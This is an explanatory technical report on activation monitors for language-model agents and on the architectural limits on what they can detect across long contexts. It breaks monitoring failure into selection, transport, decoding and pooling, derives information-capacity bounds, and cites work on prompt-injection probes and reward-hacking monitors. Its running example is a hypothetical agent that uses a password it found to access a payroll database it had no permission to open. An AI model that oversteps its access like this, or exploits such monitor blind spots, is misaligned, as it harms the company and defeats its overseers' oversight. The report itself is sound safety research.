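# What internal monitoring of language models can miss in long contexts, and how model architecture limits it

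## What does an activation monitor read, and how does a past event reach it?

An activation monitor is a program that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text and uses them to estimate whether the model is doing something harmful or deceptive, or helping a user do so. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads the text. Activation monitors need much less extra computation because the monitored model already computes these numbers, and they may pick up information that never appears in the text.

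Developers already run activation monitors on public systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the small classifiers that Google uses on Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's safeguards include activation classifiers against the same kind of abuse. OpenAI's system card for that model, *GPT-5.6*, says such classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.

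Monitoring gets harder when the model works as an agent. Software then runs the model in a loop in which the model writes a command and the software carries it out and feeds the result back as new text. The loop can run for hundreds of steps, so an event that matters at one step may have happened many steps earlier.

Suppose an agent is sorting a company's old sales reports. At step 12 it opens a configuration file that contains the password to the payroll database, which it doesn't need for the task. At step 900 a report refers to salary figures that the agent has no permission to open, and the agent uses the password to log in to the payroll database. At roughly 140 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, about 124,000 tokens separate the two events. A monitor that reads only the activations at step 900 can connect the login with the configuration file only if those activations contain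 information about the file. Whether they do depends on a few parts of the model.

### Layers and the residual stream

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. The vector that the last layer produces at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. The worked example here is Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. It has 80 layers, and the figures for it in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) imply vectors of 8,192 numbers.

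No layer replaces the vector. Each one reads it through a linear map, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At position $t$, after layer $\ell$, it is

$$x_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(0)} + \sum_{m=1}^{\ell}\left(a_t^{(m)} + f_t^{(m)}\right),$$

where $x_t^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector, $a_t^{(m)}$ is what the attention part of layer $m$ adds, and $f_t^{(m)}$ is what its feed-forward network adds. In this report "activation" means such a vector, for one token at one layer. Whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do clear out old material. The residual stream has also become the standard place to attach a probe, according to *Undercurrent*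 (2026), which describes software for running probes on live models.

The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, and only attention moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one. So whatever the stream at step 900 contains about step 12 came in through attention, unless the agent has just written it out again as text.

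### One attention head

Each layer of Llama-3-70B has 64 attention heads. They work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. Let $t$ be a position in step 900, $j$ any position up to and including $t$, such as a token of the password, and $x$ the residual stream as it enters the layer. The head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices and gets three much shorter vectors:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

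The query $q_t$ encodes what would be relevant at position $t$. The key $k_j$ encodes what position $j$ has to offer, and the value $v_j$ is the content that the head copies if the two match. All three have the same length, the head dimension $d_h$, which is 128 in Llama-3-70B. The match is a dot product, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$s_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{ti}}}.$$

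The head then averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix maps the average back to the full width of the stream:

$$r_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O\, r_t.$$

(Most current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so distance affects the score too.)

Suppose a head attends to four positions, and the password token scores 4 while the other three score 1, 1 and 0. The softmax exponentiates these scores to get 54.6, 2.7, 2.7 and 1, then divides each by their sum, so the password gets a weight of 0.89 and the other three share 0.11. The head then writes mostly the password's value vector into the stream, mixed with a little of the other three.

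Putting the definitions together shows that the head really consists of two machines:

$$s_{tj} = \frac{x_t^{\top}\left(W_Q^{\top} W_K\right) x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj} \left(W_O W_V\right) x_j.$$

The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ determines which tokens the head attends to, and $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. This matters for monitoring because a head can put nearly all its attention on the password and still copy only the fact that the token came from a configuration file. Both products also reduce 8,192 numbers to 128 as an intermediate step. Heads in other models are similar in size, and Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 dimensions as common.

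An attention head can read only what the model had computed at earlier positions before the head's own layer. For example, a head in layer 40 at step 900 reads keys and values that the model computed from the input to layer 40 at step 12. If the model identifies a string in the file as a payroll password only in layer 60, no later position can fetch that conclusion below layer 61. A monitor on layer 40 at step 900 would therefore find no trace of it, although the model has 20 more layers in which to use it. The conclusion can reach lower layers only as text. If the agent writes "found payroll password" in its notes at step 13, those words enter at layer 1.

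### What the model keeps of step 12

For each new token, the model reuses the keys and values of earlier tokens, stored in the KV cache, instead of reprocessing the whole context. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains why this works using the sum over $j \le t$ above, which includes the keys and values of every token so far but only the current query. An implementation can therefore discard old queries. Singh sums up the cache's use as "write-once per token and read-forever".

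In Llama-3-70B, groups of eight query heads share one set of keys and values, so each layer caches eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each per token. Over 80 layers, this makes $2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 = 163{,}840$ numbers per token, or 327,680 bytes at the usual two bytes per number. By step 900 of the example, the cache takes up about 41 gigabytes, of which a six-token password accounts for about 2 megabytes.

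The model never revises these entries. It computed the password's keys at step 12, when nothing in the context suggested that a payroll login would be useful, and a query from step 900 has to match those same keys. But the entries remain available unless the system deletes them to save memory, which Singh points out is irreversible. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) states the general rule that a stored pair may contribute to attention at every later step.

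The password can reach step 900 in several ways. An attention head at step 900 can read it directly from the cache entries of step 12. Heads at an intermediate step, such as step 400, can copy part of it into the residual stream, and later heads can then read that part from the cache entries of step 400. The agent can also write the password down. Each route ends with an attention head reading the cache, and a model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads at every position that could do this.

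### The kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from one activation $x$, using a learned direction $w$ and offset $b$, and raises an alarm if $z$ exceeds a threshold. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) treat a linear probe on a single layer as the field's baseline. Kramár and colleagues also take their activations from one layer in the middle of the model.

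A long input has many positions, but the monitor makes a single decision about whether to raise an alarm, so a probe also needs a pooling rule to combine many scores into one. The simplest rule is to average them. An attention probe instead uses a weighted average, with weights that depend on comparing a learned query with the activation at each position. It resembles one of the model's own attention heads, except that the developer trains it for the monitoring task.

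A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A person or a classifier then checks which directions are active. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, applies a sparse autoencoder to a web agent. The autoencoder has a dictionary of 131,072 directions and uses 64 at a time.

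Other monitors answer questions in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models that take activations as input, along with a written question about them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) extends the input to several layers and positions. It also describes a problem in which an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. Such an oracle could correctly answer whether the agent had seen a password by using only information that a reader of the transcript would also have.

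The monitor with the widest access reads the whole cache. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) build such a monitor by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the model's matrices. The adapter stays off during the conversation, so the cached keys and values are the model's own. A special token then switches it on, and the model answers a question about what has just happened. To check that such a monitor can read internal states, they added or subtracted a fixed random vector in the residual stream of Qwen3-14B, two thirds of the way through the layers. The monitors learned to tell whether the vector had been added or subtracted, though the text gave no clue.

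In the password example, this monitor can send its own queries to the entries from step 12, so it does not depend on what the agent's heads fetched at step 900. However, its queries go through the same heads, with the same 128 dimensions.

### Four places where the event can drop out

For a monitor that reads step 900, the password can go missing at four points.

Selection fails when no attention head gives the password tokens appreciable weight. Those tokens compete with about 126,000 other positions, and the model computed their keys before the password was needed.

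Transport fails when a head finds the tokens but copies too little information from them. Whatever the head copies from a position must fit in a value vector of 128 numbers, which is then averaged with the value vectors of every other position that got some attention weight. The result may still indicate that there was a credential without preserving its characters.

Decoding fails when the information is in the activation but the monitor cannot extract it. A probe may be on the wrong layer. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained a probe for the same property on every layer of eight models, and the best layer was the 2nd of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B but the 38th of 78 in GLM-5.2. A monitor may also look for the wrong directions, which is a risk when a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions.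 Aghzal and colleagues studied an agent that tried to click on page elements that did not exist. Linear probes could predict these errors, but the sparse autoencoder's most informative directions had no recognisable connection with web pages or choices of action. The autoencoder and the best early probe read different layers, so this comparison is only suggestive. The probes also got substantially worse when the text format of the list of possible actions changed.

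Pooling fails when the monitor decodes the event at a few positions but thousands of scores from uninteresting positions dilute the result. Kramár and colleagues designed some of their probes specifically to avoid this.

Experiments have to establish how much of this happens over long distances, but they have shown that the whole chain works over a short one. Dong and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. They used probes that read one activation just before the agent starts to write, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On kinds of attack, task and system prompt that were not in the training data, probes on the best layer of each model reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one,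 so guessing gives 0.5.) As in the password example, information about the event has to travel to a later position, but here it travels only one step from the tool result, in contexts of at most 32,000 tokens. In the two models where Dong and colleagues compared positions, the signal was already weaker once the agent had written its next command.

### What counts as a blind spot

Selection and transport happen inside the model, and decoding and pooling happen inside the monitor. A failure at any one of these four steps does not by itself mean that oversight has failed.

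The probabilities for the next token depend on a single vector, the activation at the current position after the last layer. If the password doesn't change that vector, it can't affect the token. So if an agent's attention heads don't retrieve the password at step 900, the agent can't type it there, and a monitor that finds no trace of it has missed nothing that affected the action.

A monitor has a blind spot when the model uses a piece of information that the monitor cannot recover from what it reads. The model uses information if its behaviour would have been different had the information been different. We can test this by changing the password in the file, leaving the rest of the context alone, and running step 900 again to see whether the login changes. Oldfield and colleagues build their labels in a similar way. They run each case with and without a hint or an injected instruction,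 and count the model as influenced if it gives the suggested answer only when the suggestion is present. A blind spot is always specific to a particular monitor, because an adapter that reads the cache may recover information that a linear probe on layer 40 cannot.

A monitor can also detect something that the model fails to act on. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until the agent obeyed them. Their probe on Qwen3-8B's activations still separated injected tool results from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.999.

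The argument from the last vector is exact, but it applies to few monitors, because they seldom read that vector at every position. Information can enter the stream above the monitored layer or after the monitored position. The architecture doesn't require the model to copy the password into the stream before it needs the characters. At the start of step 900, the activation may hold little more than a disposition to log in to payroll, and attention heads can then fetch the password piece by piece as the agent types it. A probe that reads only the position before the first output token, as in the experiments of Dong and colleagues, would miss most of the password.

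A literal password is easy to trace because it appears in the login command, where a simple text search could match it with the file. Cases that leave no such string are harder. If the agent learned at step 12 that nobody reviews a certain server's logs, and preferred that server at step 900 for that reason, the transcript would show an ordinary choice between servers.

### Reading step 12 directly

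A monitor can also run at every step, reading the activations of the password tokens themselves. No attention head then has to carry information across 124,000 tokens, so the problems of distance disappear. But the sum in the attention formula runs only over positions up to the current one, so the activations at step 12 cannot reflect anything that happens later. They can show that the file holds a credential, and perhaps that the agent already has a plan for it. However, agents often open files that contain credentials, nearly always without misusing them.

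*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) gives some idea of how much the missing context matters. The study took a monitor for reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, and applied it to agents rather than single answers. The signal was still present, but its strength at a given step did not directly indicate the risk of the next action. Adding measures of the model's uncertainty and of the decision it faced improved predictions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem at Anthropic. Classifiers that judged a model's outputs in isolation had vulnerabilities, so Anthropic replaced them with ones that evaluate each response in its full conversational context.

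Aghzal and colleagues describe the same difficulty, starting from the visible failure. An agent can make a wrong decision and then execute many steps correctly before the damage shows, so an analysis of the step where the failure appears may miss the decision that caused it. In their web agent, a probe on the activation before the first output token predicted a nonexistent page element with an AUROC of 0.80, but this was only a few tokens ahead, within a single step. To cover the password case, a monitor at step 12 would have to store what it found and retrieve it 888 steps later, along with every other credential, permission and remark that had looked harmless when the agent read it.

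## How much of a long context can one activation hold?

A monitor that reads only the activations at step 900 depends on the information they retain about the roughly 126,000 tokens before them. The attention formula and the number of bits in each stored number limit how much they can retain, whatever the model has learned.

### Counting the bits

Take one head at the reading position $t$ and separate what comes from earlier positions from what comes from $t$ itself:

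$$r_t = \frac{N + e^{s_{tt}}\,v_t}{Z + e^{s_{tt}}}, \qquad N = \sum_{j<t} e^{s_{tj}}\,v_j, \qquad Z = \sum_{j<t} e^{s_{tj}}.$$

However long the past is, it enters the output only through $N$, a vector of $d_h$ numbers, and $Z$, a single number that normalises the weights. If each number has $p$ bits, one head receives at most $(d_h+1)\,p$ bits about the past. A layer with $H$ heads receives at most

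$$H\,(d_h+1)\,p \ \text{ bits}.$$

The bound comes from *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024), which uses it to show that one layer cannot reliably chain facts from two large tables in its context.

Their proof covers a single layer, but the count for one reading position extends easily to $L$ layers. Because no position attends to later ones, the keys and values of the past don't depend on the token at $t$. The first layer brings at most $H(d_h+1)p$ bits about them to position $t$. Each later layer's query can depend on what earlier layers brought, but that layer still adds at most the same number of bits. Together with the token at $t$, these bits determine everything the model computes there, so the past can influence position $t$ through at most $L\,H\,(d_h+1)\,p$ bits. This bound limits only the amount of information. Proving that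 a deep model must fail at a particular task is much harder, and Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) point out in *Every Bit Counts* that researchers have proved few such results for models with more than one layer.

The activation itself is also limited, since a vector of $D$ numbers with $p$ bits each holds at most $Dp$ bits. In a model about the size of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, attention in one layer can deliver $32 \times 129 \times 16 = 66{,}048$ bits about the past, and one activation can hold $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$. These figures are nearly equal because the heads' dimensions add up to the model's width. A monitor on a single layer is therefore limited by the size of the vector. Attention could bring about 2.1 million bits to the position over all 32 layers, but a monitor would have to read the activations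 at every layer to hold that many.

Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits, so an activation of 65,536 bits could hold at most 3,855 arbitrary tokens. A transcript of a million tokens takes 17 million bits, about 259 times that capacity. There are $2^{17{,}000{,}000}$ possible transcripts of that length and only $2^{65{,}536}$ possible activations, so vast numbers of different transcripts must produce exactly the same activation.

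*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar counting argument to prove that a transformer can produce at most $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ different sequences from prompts of $m$ vectors of width $d$, where $r$ bounds the norm of the vectors and $\varepsilon$ is the precision. Beyond a certain output length, the share of possible sequences that the model can produce falls exponentially with length.

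Counting all 16 bits of each number is optimistic, because the last few are partly rounding error. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared the activations of TinyLlama-1.1B in two common 16-bit formats on 50 maths problems. The vectors differed by 0.39% after the first layer, and by less than 1.3% at every layer. Treating a 1.3% difference as random noise leaves roughly 6 usable bits per number, which would lower the ceiling in the example from 65,536 bits to about 26,000. This estimate is rough, and a monitor that always runs on the same hardware in the same format might use some of the remaining bits. Losing even one bit per number can limit what a model can compute. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that for every $p$ there is a string-comparison task that a one-layer transformer can perform with $p$ bits per number but not with $p-1$.

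### One position or all of them

The KV cache is far larger. Suppose the model has 8 key-value heads, each shared by four query heads. The cache then stores $2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 = 65{,}536$ numbers per token, or 131,072 bytes. A million tokens take up 131 gigabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for one activation. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) notes that a cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while a fixed-width state vector stays the same size.

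| What a monitor reads | Most bits it can hold | Most arbitrary tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at one position | 65,536 | 3,855 |
| All 32 layers at one position | 2.1 million | 123,000 |
| One layer at all 140 positions of a step | 9.2 million | 540,000 |
| KV cache of a million-token transcript | 1.05 trillion | 62 billion |

The third row applies to the password example. If the agent ran on this smaller model, the 126,000 tokens before step 900 would amount to about 2.1 million bits, which could fit in 33 activations. A monitor that reads every position in step 900 therefore reads more than enough activations to hold the entire history, so if it misses the password, limited capacity can't be the reason.

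The same limit on what one vector can hold applies each time the model generates a token, but the model computes a new vector for every token and can query the cache again. Over a thousand tokens of output, it can use a thousand different selections from the earlier tokens. A monitor that reads one position has access only to the selection made there.

### Whether the question comes before or after the reading

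A monitor rarely needs the full transcript. It takes one bit to record whether the agent has seen a credential, 20 bits to locate an event among a million tokens, and 102 bits to store a password of six arbitrary tokens. A single activation could hold more than 600 such passwords, so its capacity limit doesn't prevent it from containing any particular fact a monitor might need.

The 65,536-bit limit does prevent the activation from containing every such fact. Suppose a transcript has a million independent yes-or-no facts, one per token, and the monitor's developer picks one at random to ask about after the model has computed the activation. The activation can hold on average at most 0.066 bits about each fact. Fano's inequality, which converts missing information into a minimum error rate, then implies that any monitor reading that activation, however well trained, is wrong at least 35% of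 the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Peng and colleagues use the same inequality for a similar problem with lookup tables.

Real transcripts aren't lists of independent facts, so actual monitors would face a milder version of this limit, but the difficulty has the same source. By the time the model computes the activation at step 900, it has already selected which information to bring forward, based on what helps it predict text. A probe can find the password in that activation only if the password was useful for prediction. The monitor of Oldfield and colleagues reads the cache with queries that can depend on the question, so it selects information after the question is set. The limit then applies to the information needed for one answer, which is usually very little.

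### Packing 1,568 tokens into one vector

The ceiling matters little if models can use only a tiny part of it. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can reproduce from a single vector. They froze the model and placed one extra vector before the text, where an ordinary token's starting vector would go. They then adjusted only that vector, for up to 5,000 optimisation steps, to make the model predict the text. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens.

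With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens from old books. The model might have memorised those books in training, so Kuratov and colleagues also tried fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, and the limit was the same. For random words, where knowledge of English helps very little, the limit was 792 tokens.

Token counts include tokens the model could have guessed without the vector, so Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. The average was 4,866 bits for the books and 4,541 for random words, or about 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits in each case. The limit depends on the model's training as well as the vector's width. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the limit was 160 tokens of book text for the older Pythia model and 512 for Llama.

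Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, and Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that 128 vectors would let Llama-3.1-8B reproduce *The Hobbit*, which is about 120,000 tokens long. The transcript before step 900 is close to that length, and a step has 140 positions, slightly more than the 128 vectors.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the 99% criterion. The few remaining errors tend to fall on the first two tokens, and when the model continues from its own output, those errors make the rest of the text wrong too. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, vectors that scored 99.1% when the model was given the correct preceding tokens reproduced only 0.4% of the text in free generation. The researchers then lengthened the text one token at a time, requiring perfect reconstruction at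 each stage. Under this stricter requirement, the vectors still held an average of 1,438 tokens.

Those 1,438 tokens carried about 4,391 bits, or roughly 3 bits per token instead of 17, because Llama can predict much of ordinary prose. At that rate, a million-token transcript would come to 3 million bits, which is 47 times what one activation can hold, compared with 259 times at 17 bits per token. Logs and repeated file listings may compress further, but a random password hardly compresses at all.

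A packed vector may be hard for a monitor to read. Tarasov and colleagues found that it drew 20 to 60% of the attention in the intermediate layers. Placing it before a text lowered the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, even with the original text still in the context, and made the model fail almost completely at tasks that required writing an answer. When they blocked attention to the vector in the early layers, the model's abilities returned. They conclude that such a vector can reproduce text through "brittle steering", without representing the text's meaning in a form the model can use for anything else. Kuratov and colleagues had already found that repeated runs on the same text gave vectors with very different directions, often no more alike than vectors for different texts. A linear probe looks for a single direction, so it would have little to detect in these vectors.

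The experiment is good evidence that a vector can hold a lot of text, but weak evidence that models store that much in one, because the experiment used thousands of optimisation steps to find each vector, while a model computes an ordinary activation in a single pass.

### What ordinary activations retain

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to recover text from activations that models produce in normal use. They trained an adapter to translate the activation at the last token of a Wikipedia passage into inputs for a second language model, which then reconstructed the passage. For 16-token passages, the reconstructions contained about half of the original words. Results were far worse when they paired activations with unrelated passages, so the second model was not simply guessing plausible Wikipedia text.

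Recovery got worse as the text got longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a word-overlap score fell from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to 0.36 at 64. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128, and was no lower at 256. The reconstructions preserved the topic much better than the wording. In one example, the source text was about submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for best foreign-language film. The reconstruction got the award and category right but gave the 80th Academy Awards instead of the 37th. On clinical summaries, which differed from the training text, the method kept the general medical context but invented specific details.

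This suggests that an activation soon after the file would be more likely to reveal that the agent had read credentials than to reveal the password's characters. The figures are minimums, since a better decoder might recover more. They also come from passages hundreds of times shorter than an agent's transcript.

The choice of layer also affects the result. Zhao and colleagues recovered the most from layers 10 to 15 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) shows that a model can drop information quickly in its last layers. In a standard 12-layer transformer, linear probes were trained to identify the token just before the current one. Their loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the typical probability they gave to the right token fell from about 12% to 2%. The last layers turn the activation into a prediction of the next token, so a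 monitor attached there may not be able to recover even the immediate past reliably.

### When two histories give the same activation

A counting argument shows that some long transcripts must share an activation, but it doesn't identify which ones. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) found specific pairs in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. Each pair consists of a sequence of $n$ tokens and the same sequence with its last token repeated once more. They prove that as $n$ grows, the final-layer activations at the last positions of the two sequences become arbitrarily close, which they call representational collapse. Once the gap is smaller than the rounding step, the model cannot respond differently to the two sequences.

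The proof assumes that the token vectors and attention scores stay within fixed bounds, that the influence of position on a score falls to zero with distance, and that the sequences differ only in the repeated last token.

The argument starts by comparing one attention head's outputs at the end of each sequence. Both outputs average almost the same values, so they can differ by no more than the total difference between their weights, plus the weight on the extra token. Because scores are bounded, any single token's share of attention, including the extra token's, goes to zero as the sequence grows. The extra token also pushes the other tokens one position further back. This hardly changes the scores of distant tokens, which make up more and more of the total attention, so the difference between the weights also goes to zero. The residual connection then adds the same vector to both outputs,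 because both sequences end in the same token. The feed-forward network turns nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs, and the argument repeats at the next layer.

Rounding can make an attention head's outputs on two different inputs identical. Suppose a head weighs all positions equally, with a value of 1 for the digit one and 0 for the digit zero. On a zero followed by 49 ones, it outputs 49/50, or 0.9800. On a zero followed by 50 ones, it outputs 50/51, or about 0.9804. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, both round to 0.98046875.

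Barbero and colleagues saw the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. When the prompt asked how many ones were in a string of ones, the gap between the activations for neighbouring lengths was close to the rounding limit at about 50 tokens. The gap shrank more slowly when the digits varied. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations distinct.

The proof depends on its assumption about position. Barbero and colleagues show that if one sequence has attention scores 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and the other has 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the total difference between the weights stays near 0.92 at any length. The theorem also applies only to repetition, not to a distinctive event such as a password. The closest case in an agent's work would be telling whether a command had failed 200 or 201 times in a row.

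*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard language models don't satisfy the assumption about fading positional information. It proves a more general result that requires only continuous operations and bounded positional values. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a fraction $\delta$, the same for all context lengths, such that changing less than that fraction of the tokens while keeping the last token the same shifts the next-token probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$.

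The theorem does apply to a password, because six tokens out of 126,000 are 0.005% of the context, and that share keeps falling as the transcript grows. For any fixed model, there must be some length beyond which changing only the password has almost no effect on the next token. The theorem doesn't give that length, but a model that retrieves single facts from long documents has evidently not reached it at those documents' lengths. Beyond that length, the model itself would lose the password, so its absence from the activation would not be a blind spot in the monitoring.

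Pasten and colleagues gave several models a string of 190 zeros to continue, then changed one zero at a random position. None of 100 such changes altered any model's next token. In further tests, changes near the end of the string had the most effect, and early changes had almost none. The unchanged next tokens are weak evidence of lost information, though, because zero is a sensible continuation of a string that is almost all zeros.

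Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that two different prompts almost never produce the same final activation at the last token. The two activations can match only if the model's weights satisfy an exact relation, which random initialisation followed by ordinary training has probability zero of producing. They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. They infer that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information.

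Both results are correct, because the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, so two activations that differ only in the thousandth decimal place count as different. With 16 bits per number, some prompts must share an activation once prompts are longer than 3,855 tokens, but a random sample has essentially no chance of finding such a collision. If activations were spread evenly over the available values, two prompts would collide with probability $2^{-65{,}536}$. Random sampling would also miss the collapsing pairs that Barbero and colleagues specially constructed.

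von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, examined the margin between activations as well as exact collisions. In Llama-3 and Qwen models there were no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. For the hardest pairs of prompts, the distance between activations per differing token shrank as contexts got longer. A small distance makes two histories harder to tell apart in practice even when they never coincide, so the claim that a failed probe can't be due to missing information is too strong for long contexts.

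Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly from the activations at every position, which is much easier than recovering it from the last activation alone. The algorithm works from left to right. Given the tokens so far, it tries candidates for the next one until the model's activation matches the observed activation at that position. Each activation then only needs to contain enough information to identify one token, which is 17 bits or fewer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, the algorithm recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small. They leave efficient recovery from the last activation alone to future work.

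## How does head dimension limit which earlier tokens a head can pick out?

One activation can easily hold a six-token password, but an attention head at step 900 first has to pick out the password's tokens from about 126,000 others. In Llama-3-70B, the head does this using queries and keys of only 128 numbers each. This small head dimension rules out most attention patterns, but it restricts retrieval of a single fact much less than that suggests.

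### Patterns that a narrow head cannot produce

Write one head's scores for a context of $n$ tokens as a table $S$, with a row for each query and a column for each key. Every entry is a dot product of two vectors of $d_h$ numbers, so $S$ is the product of an $n \times d_h$ matrix and a $d_h \times n$ matrix, and its rank is at most $d_h$. (Rotating queries and keys to encode position doesn't change this, since the rotated vectors still have $d_h$ numbers.) Taking logarithms of the attention weights gives

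$$\log \alpha_{tj} = s_{tj} - \log \sum_i e^{s_{ti}}.$$

The table of log-weights therefore differs from $S$ only by one constant per row, which adds at most 1 to the rank. A head of dimension 128 can produce only patterns whose logarithms form a table of rank 129 or less, whereas an $n \times n$ table of arbitrary numbers almost always has rank $n$.

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proved the corresponding theorem for a head as wide as the model's vectors. If that width is at least $n$ and the token vectors are linearly independent, then some choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produces any desired table of positive weights exactly. The proof sets the scores equal to the logarithms of the desired weights, and the independence of the token vectors guarantees that some matrices give those scores. If the width is less than $n$, there are inputs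 and tables for which no choice works. The paper's counterexample has width 1 and two tokens, whose vectors are 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero for any choice of matrices, so it scores both tokens equally and must split its attention 50/50, even if the desired split is 75/25.

In a language model, tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so almost half the entries of the table don't matter. The limit still applies to the rest. Every query from the second half of the context can attend to every key from the first half, so these queries and keys form a smaller table in which every entry matters. In the password example, this smaller table has about 63,000 rows and 63,000 columns, but one head can give its log-weights a rank of at most 129.

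Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind in BERT-large, a language model with vectors of 1,024 numbers that was trained mostly on inputs of 128 tokens. Replacing 8 heads of dimension 128 with 32 heads of dimension 32, at the same parameter count, lowered the model's score on a question-answering test from 90.9 to 90.5 and its accuracy on an inference test from 85.0% to 84.4%. They recommend making the head dimension equal to the input length. That isn't practical for agents, because the computation needed for attention would then grow with the cube of the length, as Hajra (2026) points out in *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability*. Matching the head dimension to the length wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions either, since 126,000 vectors of 8,192 numbers can't be linearly independent.

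### Picking out one token takes far fewer dimensions

The theorem concerns exact weights for every query and key at once, but to retrieve a password, a head only has to score one key well above the others.

A head with dimension 1 can be unable to pick out some tokens. If three keys are the numbers −1, 0 and 1, a positive query scores the last one highest and a negative query scores the first one highest, so the middle key never scores highest. In two dimensions, any number of keys can be spaced evenly around a circle, and a query pointing at one of them scores it highest. But with 126,000 unit-length keys on the circle, the best key's score is only about one billionth higher than its neighbours' scores, a difference that 16-bit rounding would erase.

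A few more dimensions let the matching key outscore the others by a usable margin. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) gives every item a random code of $d_h$ signs, each +1 or −1. An item's key is its own code, and a query is the code of the item it should find. Suppose the password's code is (+ + − + − − + −). A query for the password agrees with the password's key in all eight places and scores 8. Another key, (+ − − + + − + +), agrees with the query in five places and disagrees in three, so it scores 5 − 3 = 2.

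For codes of length $d_h$, the correct key scores $d_h$, while a wrong key's score is a sum of random signs, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{d_h}$. A standard bound on such sums (Hoeffding's inequality) gives

$$P\left(\text{a wrong key scores more than } \tfrac{d_h}{2}\right) \le e^{-d_h/8}.$$

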